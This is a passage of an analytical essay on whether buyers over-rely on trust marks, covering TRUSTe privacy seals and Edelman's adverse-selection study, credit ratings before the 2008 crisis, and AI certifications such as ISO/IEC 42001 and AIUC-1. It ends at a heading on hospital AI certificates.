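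TRUSTe began in 1997 as a Californian non-profit and became a for-profit company in 2008. According to the FTC's complaint against it, the seal's requirements covered how openly a site explained its use of personal information, how TRUSTe verified the site's privacy practices, and what choices the site gave visitors. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) reports that TRUSTe at first required only that a site have a privacy policy, whatever the policy allowed.

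Websites paid TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year for the seal. TRUSTe earned this fee only from the sites it certified.

Visitors had good reason to think the TRUSTe seal meant more than it did. Workplace Privacy Report (2014) quotes TRUSTe's website as telling visitors that a site with the seal "respects your online privacy". But TRUSTe's terms and conditions prohibited visitors from relying on its certifications. *Why So Skeptical* (Lins, Greulich and colleagues, 2024) cites a study from 2000 in which more than half of consumers wrongly assumed that a seal's issuer approved of the site's business practices.

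### Edelman's comparison

Edelman examined about half a million popular websites, using a large American internet provider's traffic data. To classify them, he relied on SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tests websites automatically. The software enters a new email address in each registration form and counts the messages that arrive. It also installs the programs a site offers on a virtual computer, scans them for spyware, and looks for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites. Edelman treated sites that failed these tests as untrustworthy. (He disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.)

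In January 2006, TRUSTe's membership list included Direct Revenue, which made advertising software that could install itself without consent and disguise itself as a printer driver. It also included MaxMoolah, a site that offered "free" gifts. Giving MaxMoolah an email address led to 485 messages a week from a wide range of senders.

| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
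| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnline privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnline privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

TRUSTe's poor result could partly reflect which site owners seek a privacy seal. Owners of sites with registration forms and downloads have more reason to seek one, and their sites can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways than a page of text can. To account for this, Edelman compared only sites with forms or downloads, and adjusted for their traffic and type of address (such as .com or .org). The gap narrowed but remained statistically significant. His estimates imply that certified sites in this group were about one and a half times as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. These controls are crude, since they can't distinguish a bank from an advertising company with equally complex pages.

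BBBOnline, the Better Business Bureau's rival seal, was stricter about whom it admitted. Applicants had to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, while TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. Neither seal restricted software downloads or the amount of email a site sent. If BBBOnline's members were safer, it was probably because its admission process kept out bad businesses.

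The evidence that they were safer is weak, however. About seven of the 287 sites would have failed at the general rate, and chance alone would produce three or fewer failures about 7% of the time. The strict process was also slow. BBBOnline reported only 631 privacy certificates in total and later closed the programme to new applicants.

### How a seal attracts the wrong sites

Edelman attributes TRUSTe's result to adverse selection, in which worse sellers are more likely than better ones to seek a mark. Adverse selection also occurs in insurance, where people who expect to live long are more eager to buy an annuity, which pays an income for life.

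Suppose, with invented figures, that a seal would bring an online shop $50,000 in extra sales and cost $12,000 in fees and paperwork. An honest shop would keep only $10,000 of those sales after buying and shipping the goods, which is less than the seal costs, so it would not apply. A dishonest shop that sends out worthless goods would keep $40,000. If the issuer only asks applicants to describe their own practices, the dishonest shop would apply and gain $28,000 after paying for the seal. If the issuer checks what customers receive, the dishonest shop would have to send proper goods to pass, so it too would keep only $10,000 and have no reason to apply.

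If visitors understood that TRUSTe's seal was lax, they would ignore it and sites would stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that a lax seal can survive because some visitors are naive and others learn slowly. TRUSTe's founding members were trustworthy companies that preferred private certification to regulation by the FTC. They gave the seal a good reputation that later, less trustworthy members could profit from.

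TRUSTe's old membership lists fit this account. None of the 61 members in July 1998 counted as untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. The last figure is apparently below 5.4% because it covers all 1,554 members, not just those among the popular sites. But Edelman had to judge past members by their later behaviour. A bad site that closed before SiteAdvisor could test it may not have been counted, which would make the early lists look more trustworthy than they were.

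Stricter checks might not completely solve the problem. Pavlovic (2008) argues in *Dynamics, robustness and fragility of trust* that trust tends to concentrate on those who already have it, which makes them attractive targets for attackers who adapt. In that model, networks of trust would probably remain vulnerable even if certifiers were perfectly diligent.

### What a visitor should have concluded

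Edelman's counts allow the same Bayes calculation as the university's purchase, this time with real figures. Of the 13,198 untrustworthy sites, 50 had the TRUSTe seal, or 0.379%. Of the 516,183 trustworthy ones, 874 had it, or 0.169%. Before looking for a seal, a visitor to one of these sites faced a 2.49% chance that it was untrustworthy. Once the visitor saw the seal, the chance became:

(0.0249 × 0.00379) / (0.0249 × 0.00379 + 0.9751 × 0.00169) ≈ 5.4%

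A seal should reassure visitors only if trustworthy sites are more likely to carry it than untrustworthy ones. Untrustworthy sites were 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to carry the TRUSTe seal. If the same ratio held for obscure sites, a visitor who thought such a site had a 20% chance of being untrustworthy should have raised that estimate to about 36% on seeing the seal. The gap was smaller among sites with forms or downloads, but it would still raise the estimate to about 27%.

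Nearly 95% of certified sites passed SiteAdvisor's tests, so visitors had no reason to leave a site just because it displayed the seal. But anyone who was less careful about spam or spyware because of the seal was relying on it too much.

### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding on its blog and described its process as rigorous. It reported that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn certification, and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first.

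The 12% figure means little without knowing which applicants failed. Suppose that 15 of 100 applicants are untrustworthy and the issuer rejects 12. If all 12 are untrustworthy, only three of the 88 certified sites are untrustworthy, or 3.4%. If the issuer rejects applicants for reasons unrelated to trustworthiness, about 15% of the certified sites will be untrustworthy. Neither result would show whether certified sites are better than sites that never applied, which is the comparison Edelman made.

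The required changes are also weak evidence of safety. A site could satisfy a disclosure rule by stating in its privacy policy that it shares email addresses, and visitors would receive as much spam as before.

TRUSTe also responded about four sites that Edelman had named. It said that Direct Revenue and MaxMoolah were no longer in the programme, and that FunWebProducts had appeared on the membership list by mistake. Without FunWebProducts, the count would be 49 untrustworthy sites out of 923, which is still 5.3%. Webhancer kept its certification but would have to submit its software to a new programme. In the comments, Carolyn Hodge wrote on TRUSTe's behalf that some companies had left the programme because Edelman had pointed them out. This supports his complaint that outsiders were finding the problems.

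Edelman and TRUSTe also disagree about enforcement. Edelman found that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had concluded that none required a member to change anything. TRUSTe replied that complaints had led to severe sanctions, including the public removal of Gratis Internet, which New York's attorney general later sued. According to Edelman, however, TRUSTe had investigated Gratis in 2004 and cleared it. The attorney general's case revealed that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users despite promising not to.

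TRUSTe's best argument was that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. A site could send hundreds of emails a week and install unwanted software without breaking the seal's rules. Edelman's comparison therefore does not show that TRUSTe misapplied its own standards. He defends the measure by arguing that visitors seem to treat seals as a general sign of good business practices. If so, they misunderstood what the seals covered, and TRUSTe's advertising did little to prevent that mistake. A commenter on the blog listed cases in which TRUSTe had declined to act against members because the problem involved software, then asked where the seal's limits were published.

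Edelman also cites some evidence about privacy itself. In a 2002 study, Robert LaRose and Nora Rifon scored 200 sites by hand and found that the privacy policies of certified sites allowed more invasive data collection than those of uncertified sites. The sample is small, but TRUSTe's objection about scope does not apply to this study.

### The annual reviews that did not happen

In November 2014, TRUSTe agreed to settle FTC charges. Under TRUSTe's published requirements, every member had to be recertified each year. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe skipped the annual review more than 1,000 times from 2006 until January 2013.

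The FTC did not say how many reviews were due. If TRUSTe had kept about 1,500 members throughout those seven years, around 10,500 reviews would have been due, and TRUSTe would have missed roughly one in ten. A site whose review was missed may still have followed the rules, but TRUSTe had not checked. Even a careful visitor could not have known that a review had been missed. Clicking on the seal opened a page on TRUSTe's website that confirmed the member's name and the seal's validity date but did not show whether the latest review had taken place.

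The second charge concerned TRUSTe's independence. TRUSTe had required members to describe it in their privacy policies as a non-profit organisation, and after it became a for-profit company, it recertified some members that still used this wording. A few policies kept the wording until autumn 2013, which could have led visitors to underestimate TRUSTe's financial interest in certifying sites.

TRUSTe paid $200,000 under the FTC's final order of March 2015, without admitting or denying the allegations. Until at least 2035, the order forbids TRUSTe to misrepresent how, or how often, it reviews members. Millar and Marshall report in *FTC Seeks Comments on Proposed Changes to TRUSTe’s COPPA Safe Harbor Program* that TRUSTe later settled with New York's attorney general over allegations that it had not adequately assessed whether certified sites let third parties track children.

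Governments also relied on privacy seals. In 1999 the FTC endorsed them as an alternative to comprehensive privacy regulation. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) adds that American companies could receive personal data from Europe under the Safe Harbor agreement by joining a seal programme such as TRUSTe's. The paper raises this history when discussing certification for machine-learning systems because certification schemes, like the seal programmes, would depend on their members' fees.

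### Seals and completed purchases

The best evidence on what shoppers do comes from experiments with other seals. *The value of third-party assurance seals in online retailing* (Özpolat, Gao and colleagues, 2013) analysed 9,098 shopping sessions at one online retailer. The data came from an experiment in which a large seal provider showed the seal to randomly selected shoppers. The researchers found strong evidence that the seal made shoppers more likely to complete a purchase.

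In *Getting the Most out of Third Party Trust Seals*, two of the same researchers, Özpolat and Jank (2015), studied more than 250,000 transactions at 493 retailers, again from a seal provider's randomised experiments. They found that seals helped small retailers more than large ones and worked better on new shoppers than on experienced ones. Showing more than two seals could make shoppers less likely to buy.

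*Why Trust Seals Matter in E-Commerce* (Bazzanella, 2025), an article for online fashion shops, gives effect sizes that apparently come from this second study. The seal raised the odds of completing a purchase by 14.11% and revenue by 10.25%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so purchases rose by less than 14%. If 25% of shoppers would buy without the seal, about 27.6% would buy with it.

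Digital Commerce 360 reports a result of similar size from a furniture retailer's own test, in which shoppers who saw the buySAFE seal were 7.6% more likely to buy. That seal came with guarantees, including up to $10,000 of protection if someone stole a customer's identity through the site. Shoppers who bought because of these guarantees were responding to a real benefit, whereas TRUSTe's seal offered no such compensation.

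The randomised experiments measure behaviour more directly than the AI label experiments, since shoppers were spending their own money, but they do not measure whether seals displace shoppers' own checks. A shopper who sees a seal may skip the privacy policy because of it, or may never have intended to read the policy. Özpolat and Jank describe seals as partly substituting for a shopper's experience and a retailer's sales volume, which suggests that shoppers rely on seals when they have little other information. The seal provider could have measured displacement by recording whether shoppers who saw the seal opened fewer pages about privacy, returns or the company.

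The experiments also cannot show whether a seal is accurate, because they compare the same shops with and without it, and the shops are equally safe in both groups. Shoppers respond to the image and what they believe it means, and they usually find out only later whether the shop deserved their trust. Equally convincing seals from a strict issuer and a lax one could therefore raise sales by the same amount, and a forged seal could also work until someone noticed.

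A company can have good commercial reasons to renew a seal that gives visitors no useful information. TRUSTe advertised that one customer, Realty Tracker, credited the seal with an increase in registrations. More registrations show that the seal reassured visitors, but not that the site was safe. The finding that small retailers benefit most also helps explain adverse selection, since an unknown site, honest or not, has more to gain from a seal than a famous one.

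### When visitors become sceptical

Bad publicity can make a seal less reassuring. Lins and colleagues showed 757 Americans a website for an invented cloud storage service with an invented security seal. Most then read one of four versions of a magazine article, while a control group read none. Each version described the seal as reliable or unreliable and its issuer as credible or not. The researchers based the negative versions partly on the TRUSTe scandal.

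People who read that both the seal and its issuer were sound doubted them less than any of the other three groups did. Which article people read accounted for about 9% of the variation in disbelief in the seal and 7% in mistrust of its issuer. Criticism of the issuer made people rate the seal as unreliable even when the article described the seal favourably.

People who mistrusted the issuer also tended to mistrust the storage company, and many suspected the company of using the seal to manipulate them. The researchers measured these attitudes at about the same time, so the link is less certain than the effect of the articles. A generally suspicious person might rate everyone involved poorly, although the researchers adjusted for several such personality traits.

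Lins and colleagues call the result a "boomerang effect", meaning that a seal can damage trust in the company that displays it. Their experiment does not establish this, because no group saw the website without the seal. Even the control group saw it, so the experiment cannot show whether a discredited seal lowers trust compared with having no seal or merely fails to raise it.

The experiment also showed participants the bad news, whereas a shopper at a checkout page sees only the seal and would have to remember the scandal or look it up. This may be why shoppers in the field experiments responded well to seals even though critics had been attacking the seals for years.

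## Credit ratings and investors' own analysis

Shoppers who see a website seal can only buy or leave, but bond investors can also bargain over the interest rate, and they demand a higher one when they think a bond is risky. If investors demand different rates on otherwise similar bonds with the same rating, they have probably considered more than the rating. Economists have used this reasoning to test how much professional buyers relied on credit ratings before the 2007–2009 financial crisis.

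### Triple-A ratings and the mortgage crisis

A mortgage-backed security is a claim on the payments from a pool of home loans. The issuer usually divides the pool into layers called tranches. When borrowers stop paying, the senior tranches lose money only after the junior ones have lost their full value. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of the remaining risk. Triple-A, the highest grade, means the agency considers the investor extremely unlikely to lose money. The issuer pays for the rating, so the agencies face the same conflict of interest as SOC 2 auditors. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the three largest agencies doubled their yearly revenue between 2002 and 2007, to over $6 billion, mostly by rating complex products.

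Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to investigate the 2008 crisis. Its *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* reports that Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities from 2000 to 2007. Moody's also rated $736 billion of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), many of which repackaged mortgage securities into new tranches.

According to NBER's *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches of mortgage and other repackaged debt in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been rated triple-A. In November 2007 alone, about 500 tranches fell by more than ten notches, enough to turn a triple-A security into junk. The Commission's final report concluded that the crisis "could not have happened without the rating agencies" (quoted in Lizarraga 2023, *Ending SEC Reliance on Credit Ratings*).

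These downgrades show that the ratings were of poor quality, but not that investors had relied on them. Several members of Congress claimed that investors had done no analysis of their own, which can be checked against the prices investors paid.

### Did prices predict trouble?

Adelino (2010), in *Essays on Securitization and the Resolution of Financial Distress*, asks in the title of the first chapter, "Do Investors Rely Only on Ratings?" The study covers 67,412 securities from 5,712 deals, part of a database with about 80% of the American residential mortgage securities issued from 2003 to 2007. For each security, Adelino calculated the yield spread at issue, which is the extra interest it paid over US government debt of similar maturity. The study then tests whether securities with higher spreads were more likely to suffer a downgrade or default by September 2008. (Adelino could not observe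 actual defaults, so a rating of CC or lower, near the bottom of the scale, counts as one.)

The test compares securities with the same rating, issued in the same quarter, and adjusts for their maturity and type. The remaining differences in spread predicted which securities got into trouble, which would not have happened if investors had relied only on ratings. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of spreads raised the probability of a downgrade by 12% to 18% and of default by 23% to 33%. The claim that investors did no analysis of their own is therefore wrong for the market as a whole.

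For each rating, the table shows how much the same move, from the 25th to the 75th percentile of spreads within that rating, changed the probability of trouble.

| Rating at issue | Share downgraded | Change in chance of downgrade | Change in chance of default | Statistically reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple-A | 19.5% | +0.1 points | 0.0 points | No |
| AA | 48.4% | +2.8 points | +2.2 points | Yes |
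| A | 60.7% | +3.9 points | +3.1 points | Yes |
| BBB | 68.7% | +6.3 points | +6.3 points | Yes |
| BB | 84.9% | +5.8 points | +7.7 points | Yes |

The triple-A row includes only the lowest-priority triple-A tranche from each pool. A deal usually had several triple-A tranches, and the contract made some safer than others, so investors could rank the tranches within a deal without examining the loans. Adelino left out the safer ones to test whether investors could tell a good deal from a bad one.

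A shortage of data does not fully explain the lack of an effect for triple-A securities. Based on the reported standard error, one extra percentage point of spread changed a triple-A security's chance of a downgrade by between −1.4 and +1.6 points. The estimates for lower ratings are between 5.1 and 6.3 points. Rarer triple-A downgrades would account for some of this difference, but a study this large should have detected an effect of similar strength.

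In a further test, Adelino looked at cases where prices and ratings disagreed. Some A-rated securities, for example, paid higher spreads than BBB-rated ones issued in the same quarter, which suggests investors thought they were riskier. The investors were right more often than the agencies. The downgrade rate for the A-rated securities in this comparison was 11 percentage points higher than for the BBB-rated ones, or four points higher after adjusting for their other features. Between triple-A and AA securities, ratings usually predicted better than prices.

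About 90% of the rated securities in the sample, by value, were triple-A, so investors who considered more than the rating were mostly buying the remaining 10%. The main exception was the largest quarter of deals, where triple-A spreads did predict downgrades.

These results depend on downgrades being a fair measure of trouble. The agencies that had misjudged the securities also decided when to downgrade them, and triple-A downgrades were still rising when the data ended. Up to March and June 2008, triple-A securities with higher spreads were downgraded less than those with lower spreads. By September, spreads predicted downgrades among fixed-rate triple-A securities, but not among floating-rate ones. The contrast with lower ratings is strong, but a later cut-off might have weakened it.

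### Displacement and other explanations

Buyers of junior tranches evidently learned something about the loans that the rating did not capture. Buyers of triple-A tranches could have used the same information, often about the same pool, but the prices they paid show little sign that they did. The obvious explanation is that they skipped their own due diligence because an agency had already given the tranche its highest grade. Prices are only indirect evidence of this, because nobody recorded which documents the buyers read.

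Another possibility is that triple-A investors had little reason to analyse the deals. Adelino adapts a model by the economists Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor, in which analysing a deal has a fixed cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that the analysis costs $50,000, and that a bad pool of loans raises expected losses by 3% on the junior tranche but only 0.1% on the senior one. Avoiding the bad pool is then worth $300,000 on a $10 million investment in the junior tranche, but only $10,000 on the same investment in the senior one. For the senior investor, the analysis is worth its cost only if the investment exceeds $50 million. This would also explain why triple-A prices were more informative in the largest deals, where investors could buy more at once.

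On this account, investors in the senior tranches may be relying on the junior tranches' protection as much as on the rating. Adelino's data cannot separate the two, because triple-A securities were also the last to lose money.

The decision could be sensible for an individual investor and still rest on a misunderstanding of what the rating covered. Coval, Jurek and Stafford, whose work Adelino cites, argue that investors priced in the chance of default but ignored when defaults would happen. Senior mortgage tranches tend to fail only in a severe downturn, when losses hurt most and many other investments fail too. An investor who treated a triple-A mortgage security as equivalent to a triple-A corporate bond made a scope error, because the rating covered only the likelihood of default, not whether it would come at a bad time.

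Lack of data is a weaker explanation. *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010) found that ratings contained useful information, since riskier pools had a smaller share of highly rated securities. But according to Adelino, the paper also shows that public information could have predicted performance better than the ratings did. The buyers of junior tranches must have had some such information too.

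Investors can have data on a deal and still not understand it. Ghent, Torous and Valkanov (2016) found that securities from more complex deals defaulted more often. Among triple-A securities, an increase of one standard deviation in complexity went with a 17% increase in defaults, so the rating was less reliable for complex deals. Yet investors did not demand higher yields on complex securities, which suggests that they did not see them as riskier.

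Junior and triple-A tranches may also have had different buyers. Junior tranches went to specialised mortgage funds and to CDOs, while many triple-A buyers were large institutions looking for safe assets. In 2007, 99% of the mortgage securities that the government-sponsored lender Fannie Mae had bought from private issuers were triple-A. Fannie Mae also had a government target for financing affordable housing, which gave it a reason to buy unrelated to the quality of any particular deal. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission describes foreign investors who wanted assets almost as safe as US government debt but with a slightly higher return.

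If these buyers would never have analysed the loans themselves, the rating did not replace any analysis. Without the rating, they would probably have bought something else. Hospitals that cannot test AI models are in a similar position.

CDOs complicate the contrast between careful junior buyers and passive senior ones. Tranches below triple-A could be hard to sell, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission explains that CDOs created new demand for them. The banks that set up CDOs then divided these tranches again and sold much of the result as triple-A. Any care taken in pricing the original tranches did not protect CDO investors, who saw a new rating on a new product. Triple-A tranches of these CDOs fell earlier and further than triple-A mortgage securities.

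There is also evidence that triple-A buyers did not rely on ratings alone. He, Qian and Strahan (2011), in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, examined whether the agencies favoured large issuers, which brought them the most business. From 2004 to 2006, investors demanded higher yields on securities from large issuers than on similar ones from small issuers, even when both were triple-A. The prices of the large issuers' securities later fell further. Investors seem to have suspected that the agencies were lenient with their best customers. This can be reconciled with Adelino's findings, because triple-A buyers may have checked who issued a security, which takes seconds, without analysing the thousands of loans behind it, which takes much longer.

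### Rules that rewarded the rating itself

Regulators also gave investors a reason to want triple-A securities that didn't depend on how well ratings measured risk. Banks must fund part of their assets with shareholders' money, called capital, and riskier assets require more of it. From 2002, American rules gave triple-A and AA mortgage securities a risk weight of 20%, the same as debt from government-sponsored companies. With a capital requirement of 8% of risk-weighted assets, a bank holding $100 million of these securities would need $1.6 million of capital.

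Rules published in December 2007 tied required capital to ratings even more closely. For the most senior tranches of a diversified pool, the risk weight was 7% for triple-A and at least 250% for BB. A bank holding $100 million of these securities therefore needed $560,000 of capital if they were rated triple-A and at least $20 million if they were rated BB.

Suppose a bank could choose between two triple-A securities, one of which paid more because its loans were worse. Both required the same capital, so the riskier one looked like the better deal. The capital requirement would have stayed the same even if the bank's analysts had discovered the extra risk, so the bank could benefit even from a rating it knew was too generous.

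Some investors clearly cared about these rules. Banks sponsored investment vehicles that borrowed cheaply for short periods and bought longer-term securities. Adelino reports that the American vehicles held about 94% of their assets in triple-A securities, which would require the bank to hold the least capital if it had to take them back.

An investor who paid a high price for a weak triple-A security may have trusted the rating or may have wanted the capital treatment that came with it, so the price is weaker evidence of over-reliance. AI buyers could face a similar choice if certification becomes part of purchasing rules and insurance pricing, as *Closing the AI Trust Gap* proposes. A buyer who gets cheaper insurance for choosing a certified product has less reason to look for evidence that the certificate is wrong.

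### The 2010 reform

In 2010 Congress tried to remove these rewards. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American financial reform after the crisis, ordered federal agencies to find every rule that relied on credit ratings. They then had to replace those references with their own standards of creditworthiness, according to CLMR's *SEC Report on Review of Reliance on Credit Ratings*. Mollengarden, in *Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self-Reliance*, points out that this section removed text from existing rules, although most of the act added regulation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, did not take what Lizarraga, then one of its commissioners, called its final step until June 2023.

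Removing a reward for relying on ratings does not necessarily make investors do their own analysis. In *Credit Ratings and the Cost of Municipal Financing*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen (2018) studied Moody's 2010 recalibration of its scale, which changed ratings even though the borrowers' finances had not changed. They found that ratings still mattered to investors, apart from any effect of regulation. This is better evidence than Adelino's that the rating itself influences buyers, because the risk stayed the same. However, the study concerns a different market and comes from the start of the reform period, so it cannot show what thirteen years of rule changes achieved.

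Partnoy (2017), a legal scholar and longtime critic of the rating agencies, argued that seven years after the act, investors and regulators still relied too heavily on ratings, and regulators had not yet carried out Congress's wishes for overseeing the agencies.

The most encouraging evidence concerns a different reform, an SEC rule that gives investors data on the individual loans behind some asset-backed securities. Neilson, Ryan and colleagues found that most prospective investors download these data before the securities are issued, while the price is being set. Most studies of safety marks lack such records of what buyers do. The downloads suggest that professional buyers will at least begin a check when the seller has to provide the data, but they do not prove that anyone analysed the data or changed a bid because of them.

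Credit ratings do not seem to have become more accurate after the Dodd-Frank Act. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found that agencies gave company bonds lower ratings after the act and issued more false warnings. Their downgrades also became less informative. The researchers think the agencies were protecting their reputations. Ivey (2025), in *Non-Agency MBS Ratings Disconnected From Defaults*, reports a similar trade-off in mortgage securities from 2013 to 2022, when Morningstar's ratings were more conservative than the three big agencies' but raised more false alarms. A stricter safety mark can be less useful if it also rates sound products poorly, since buyers may learn to ignore its warnings.

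### How far the comparison with AI goes

The case is relevant to AI purchasing because skilled, well-paid buyers with a lot of money at stake still seem to have skipped checks on products with the highest rating. Like many buyers of AI products with a SOC 2 report, they were buying something complex from sellers who paid for its assessment. Adelino's results also suggest that expertise is not enough to make buyers do their own checks. Buyers seem to have been more likely to look past the rating when they expected to gain more by looking. A purchasing team that knows how to test an AI product may therefore still not test it if the team expects failures to be rare or to harm someone else.

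The comparison is weaker on accuracy, which is harder to measure for safety marks than for credit ratings. A rating forecasts one outcome, whether investors will be repaid, and researchers can later count the defaults. A security report or a branded safety layer usually makes no such forecast. If a certified AI tool gives a patient's doctor a wrong summary, the error may fall outside the certificate's scope, and there may be no public record of it. Agencies also revise ratings during a bond's life, even if late, whereas an audit report describes a period that has already ended.

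AI buyers also lack a signal like the yields that made Adelino's study possible. A mortgage investor with doubts could demand a higher yield, and other investors could see it. The price of an AI product depends on its features, its costs and the competition, so a low price is weak evidence that earlier customers found it unsafe. However, an AI buyer can often run a pilot before signing, while an investor in a 30-year mortgage pool could not observe how it would perform in a housing crash before buying.

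## New certificates for AI companies and AI agents

Three newer certificates deal with AI directly, unlike SOC 2 reports. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. AIUC-1, which the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025, covers individual AI agents and makes insurance available for them. In 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a certificate for how hospitals use AI.

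| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | Joint Commission certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Competing certification firms | AIUC | The Joint Commission |
| Who pays | The certified company | The agent's vendor | Presumably the hospital |
| What assessors examine | The company's system for managing AI | The agent's behaviour and the vendor's controls | The hospital's oversight of AI |
| How often | Every year | Audit every year, tests at least every three months | Unclear |
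| What a buyer can see | The certificate, and the report if the company shares it | A badge, and the report if the vendor shares it | Unclear |
| What ends it | Expiry (usually after three years), failed surveillance or an unreported change | Expiry after 12 months or missed tests | Unclear |

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the management of AI

UL Solutions, which grew out of the fire insurers' testing bureau of 1894, is one of the firms that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. Under UL Solutions' *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026), a company hands over documents such as its AI policies, risk assessments and records of how it developed and validated its models. Assessors may also inspect its sites.

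Under its terms, the certificate covers only the management system and is not a "guarantee of safety, legality, or performance" of any AI system. For example, a vendor might measure every month how often its summariser invents facts, report the result to its board and decide that 8% is acceptable. An assessor could conclude that the vendor manages this risk properly, even if a university shopping for a summariser would not accept that error rate.

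AI products can change a great deal in three years. A certified company must therefore tell UL Solutions before it deploys any material change that could affect its conformity, including changes to models, training data, intended uses and important suppliers. If it doesn't, the certificate becomes invalid. But a buyer could not tell this from the certificate, and UL Solutions might not find out until the next annual visit. Visitors to TRUSTe's member sites likewise could not tell when a review had been missed.

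UL Solutions limits its liability to the fees and expenses paid by the company it assesses, so a careless assessment would put its reputation at risk more than its money. Certifiers do face some outside oversight, because accreditation bodies assess them, and ISO's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) adds rules on their competence and consistency.

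### AIUC-1 and tests of the agent itself

AIUC-1 comes closer to what most buyers want to know. Fin, a certified vendor of customer-service agents, describes the process in its guide *AIUC-1 Certification*. A vendor and its assessors first agree which product to cover. They gather evidence of the vendor's policies and technical controls, then test the agent for invented answers, unsafe actions and vulnerability to attacks such as prompt injection. The process takes roughly four to ten weeks.

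AIUC runs the technical tests, and an outside firm audits the vendor's controls. Sensiba, one of these audit firms, says that auditors must review production code, settings and logs, and that the agent must be tested with thousands of hostile prompts. Zeltser, a security executive, warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that vendors can meet some of the requirements on safety and on harm to society with documents alone. Zeltser advises buyers to look at the specific tests for those two areas.

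An agent that passes thousands of tests can still fail. If it handles all 3,000 test prompts correctly, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3/3,000, or 0.1%, at 95% confidence, by the statistical "rule of three". At that rate, an agent with 100,000 conversations a month would fail in about 100 of them. This calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble the real conversations. Ordinary customers are easier to handle than attackers, but real attackers can adapt to the agent in ways the test did not.

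In Fin's account, a vendor fixes the weaknesses that the tests reveal before it receives the certificate, whereas a podcast description, Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, presents the tests as pass or fail. These fixes benefit customers, but if the vendor repairs only the specific failures it was shown, similar ones may remain. A buyer should therefore ask for the agent's first test results as well as its final ones.

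According to Zeltser, the vendor also decides which agent to certify and with which tools, data and settings, because AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". These choices matter because assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish that a particular deployment is properly controlled, AIUC argues in *Response to Consultation*, its submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC recommends reassessment when an institution changes an agent's instructions, tools, permissions, data or customers.

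A buyer changes most of these things when installing a product. The university, for example, would connect a certified agent to its own student records and set its own permissions. By AIUC's reasoning, a certificate for the vendor's standard version could not show that the university's version is safe.

### Whether insurance makes the issuer careful

AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It also accredits the auditors, whom vendors choose and who compete for repeat business. Zeltser reports the critic Zack Korman's view that this creates conflicts of interest at every step, and compares the arrangement to bond issuers paying for their own credit ratings. AIUC's founders reply that careless certification would cost them money because, unlike the rating agencies, they would bear losses on what they certified.

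How much this insurance helps depends on who pays the claims. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that traditional insurers back AIUC's policy for ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voice agents. The policy covers financial losses from data leaks and invented answers. AIUC does not appear to have published the policy's limit, its exclusions or how AIUC and the other insurers divide the losses.

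AIUC's share of the losses affects whether it has a financial reason to refuse a weak agent. Suppose, using invented figures, that AIUC would earn $100,000 by certifying and insuring an agent with a 5% chance of causing a $5 million claim. The expected claim is $250,000. If AIUC bore the whole loss, it would expect to lose $150,000 and should refuse. If it bore only 10%, it would expect to pay $25,000 in claims and keep $75,000. It has a financial reason to refuse only if it bears more than 40%. The insurers bearing the rest would have good reason to examine AIUC's tests themselves, but they might learn that the tests were too lenient only after several claims.

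The incentive also applies only to losses that lead to a claim. If a customer-service agent wrongly tells someone they can't have a refund, that person may give up. A certified vendor that buys no insurance exposes AIUC to no claims. ElevenLabs holds its own policy, so a business harmed by an ElevenLabs agent would presumably have to recover the money from ElevenLabs first, under a contract that may limit what ElevenLabs owes.

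Buyers should therefore ask whether the vendor is insured, for how much and against what. Armilla AI (2026), which sells a competing liability policy backed by the Lloyd's of London insurance market, advertises limits of up to $25 million per organisation. Such cover is becoming more valuable because ordinary policies are covering less. S&P Global, citing the Financial Times, reports that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American have asked regulators to let them limit their liability for AI claims. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may also reduce cover less visibly, by changing definitions instead of adding an obvious AI exclusion. If a vendor needs a certificate to get insurance, it has a reason unrelated to safety for wanting one, much as banks had for wanting triple-A ratings.

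Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, compares the company to car safety testers. "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies," he told Fortune (2025). The comparison supports independent testing but makes AIUC's certification sound more independent than it is. American insurers fund the IIHS, which crash-tests cars, while an AI vendor pays for its own certificate and picks its auditor.

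Insurance could eventually provide a record of failures, which most safety marks lack. If AIUC published insurance claims for certified agents, along with the number of agents insured and how much they were used, outsiders could begin to judge whether its tests predict losses, as economists did when they studied whether credit ratings predict defaults.

### A certificate for hospitals that use AI

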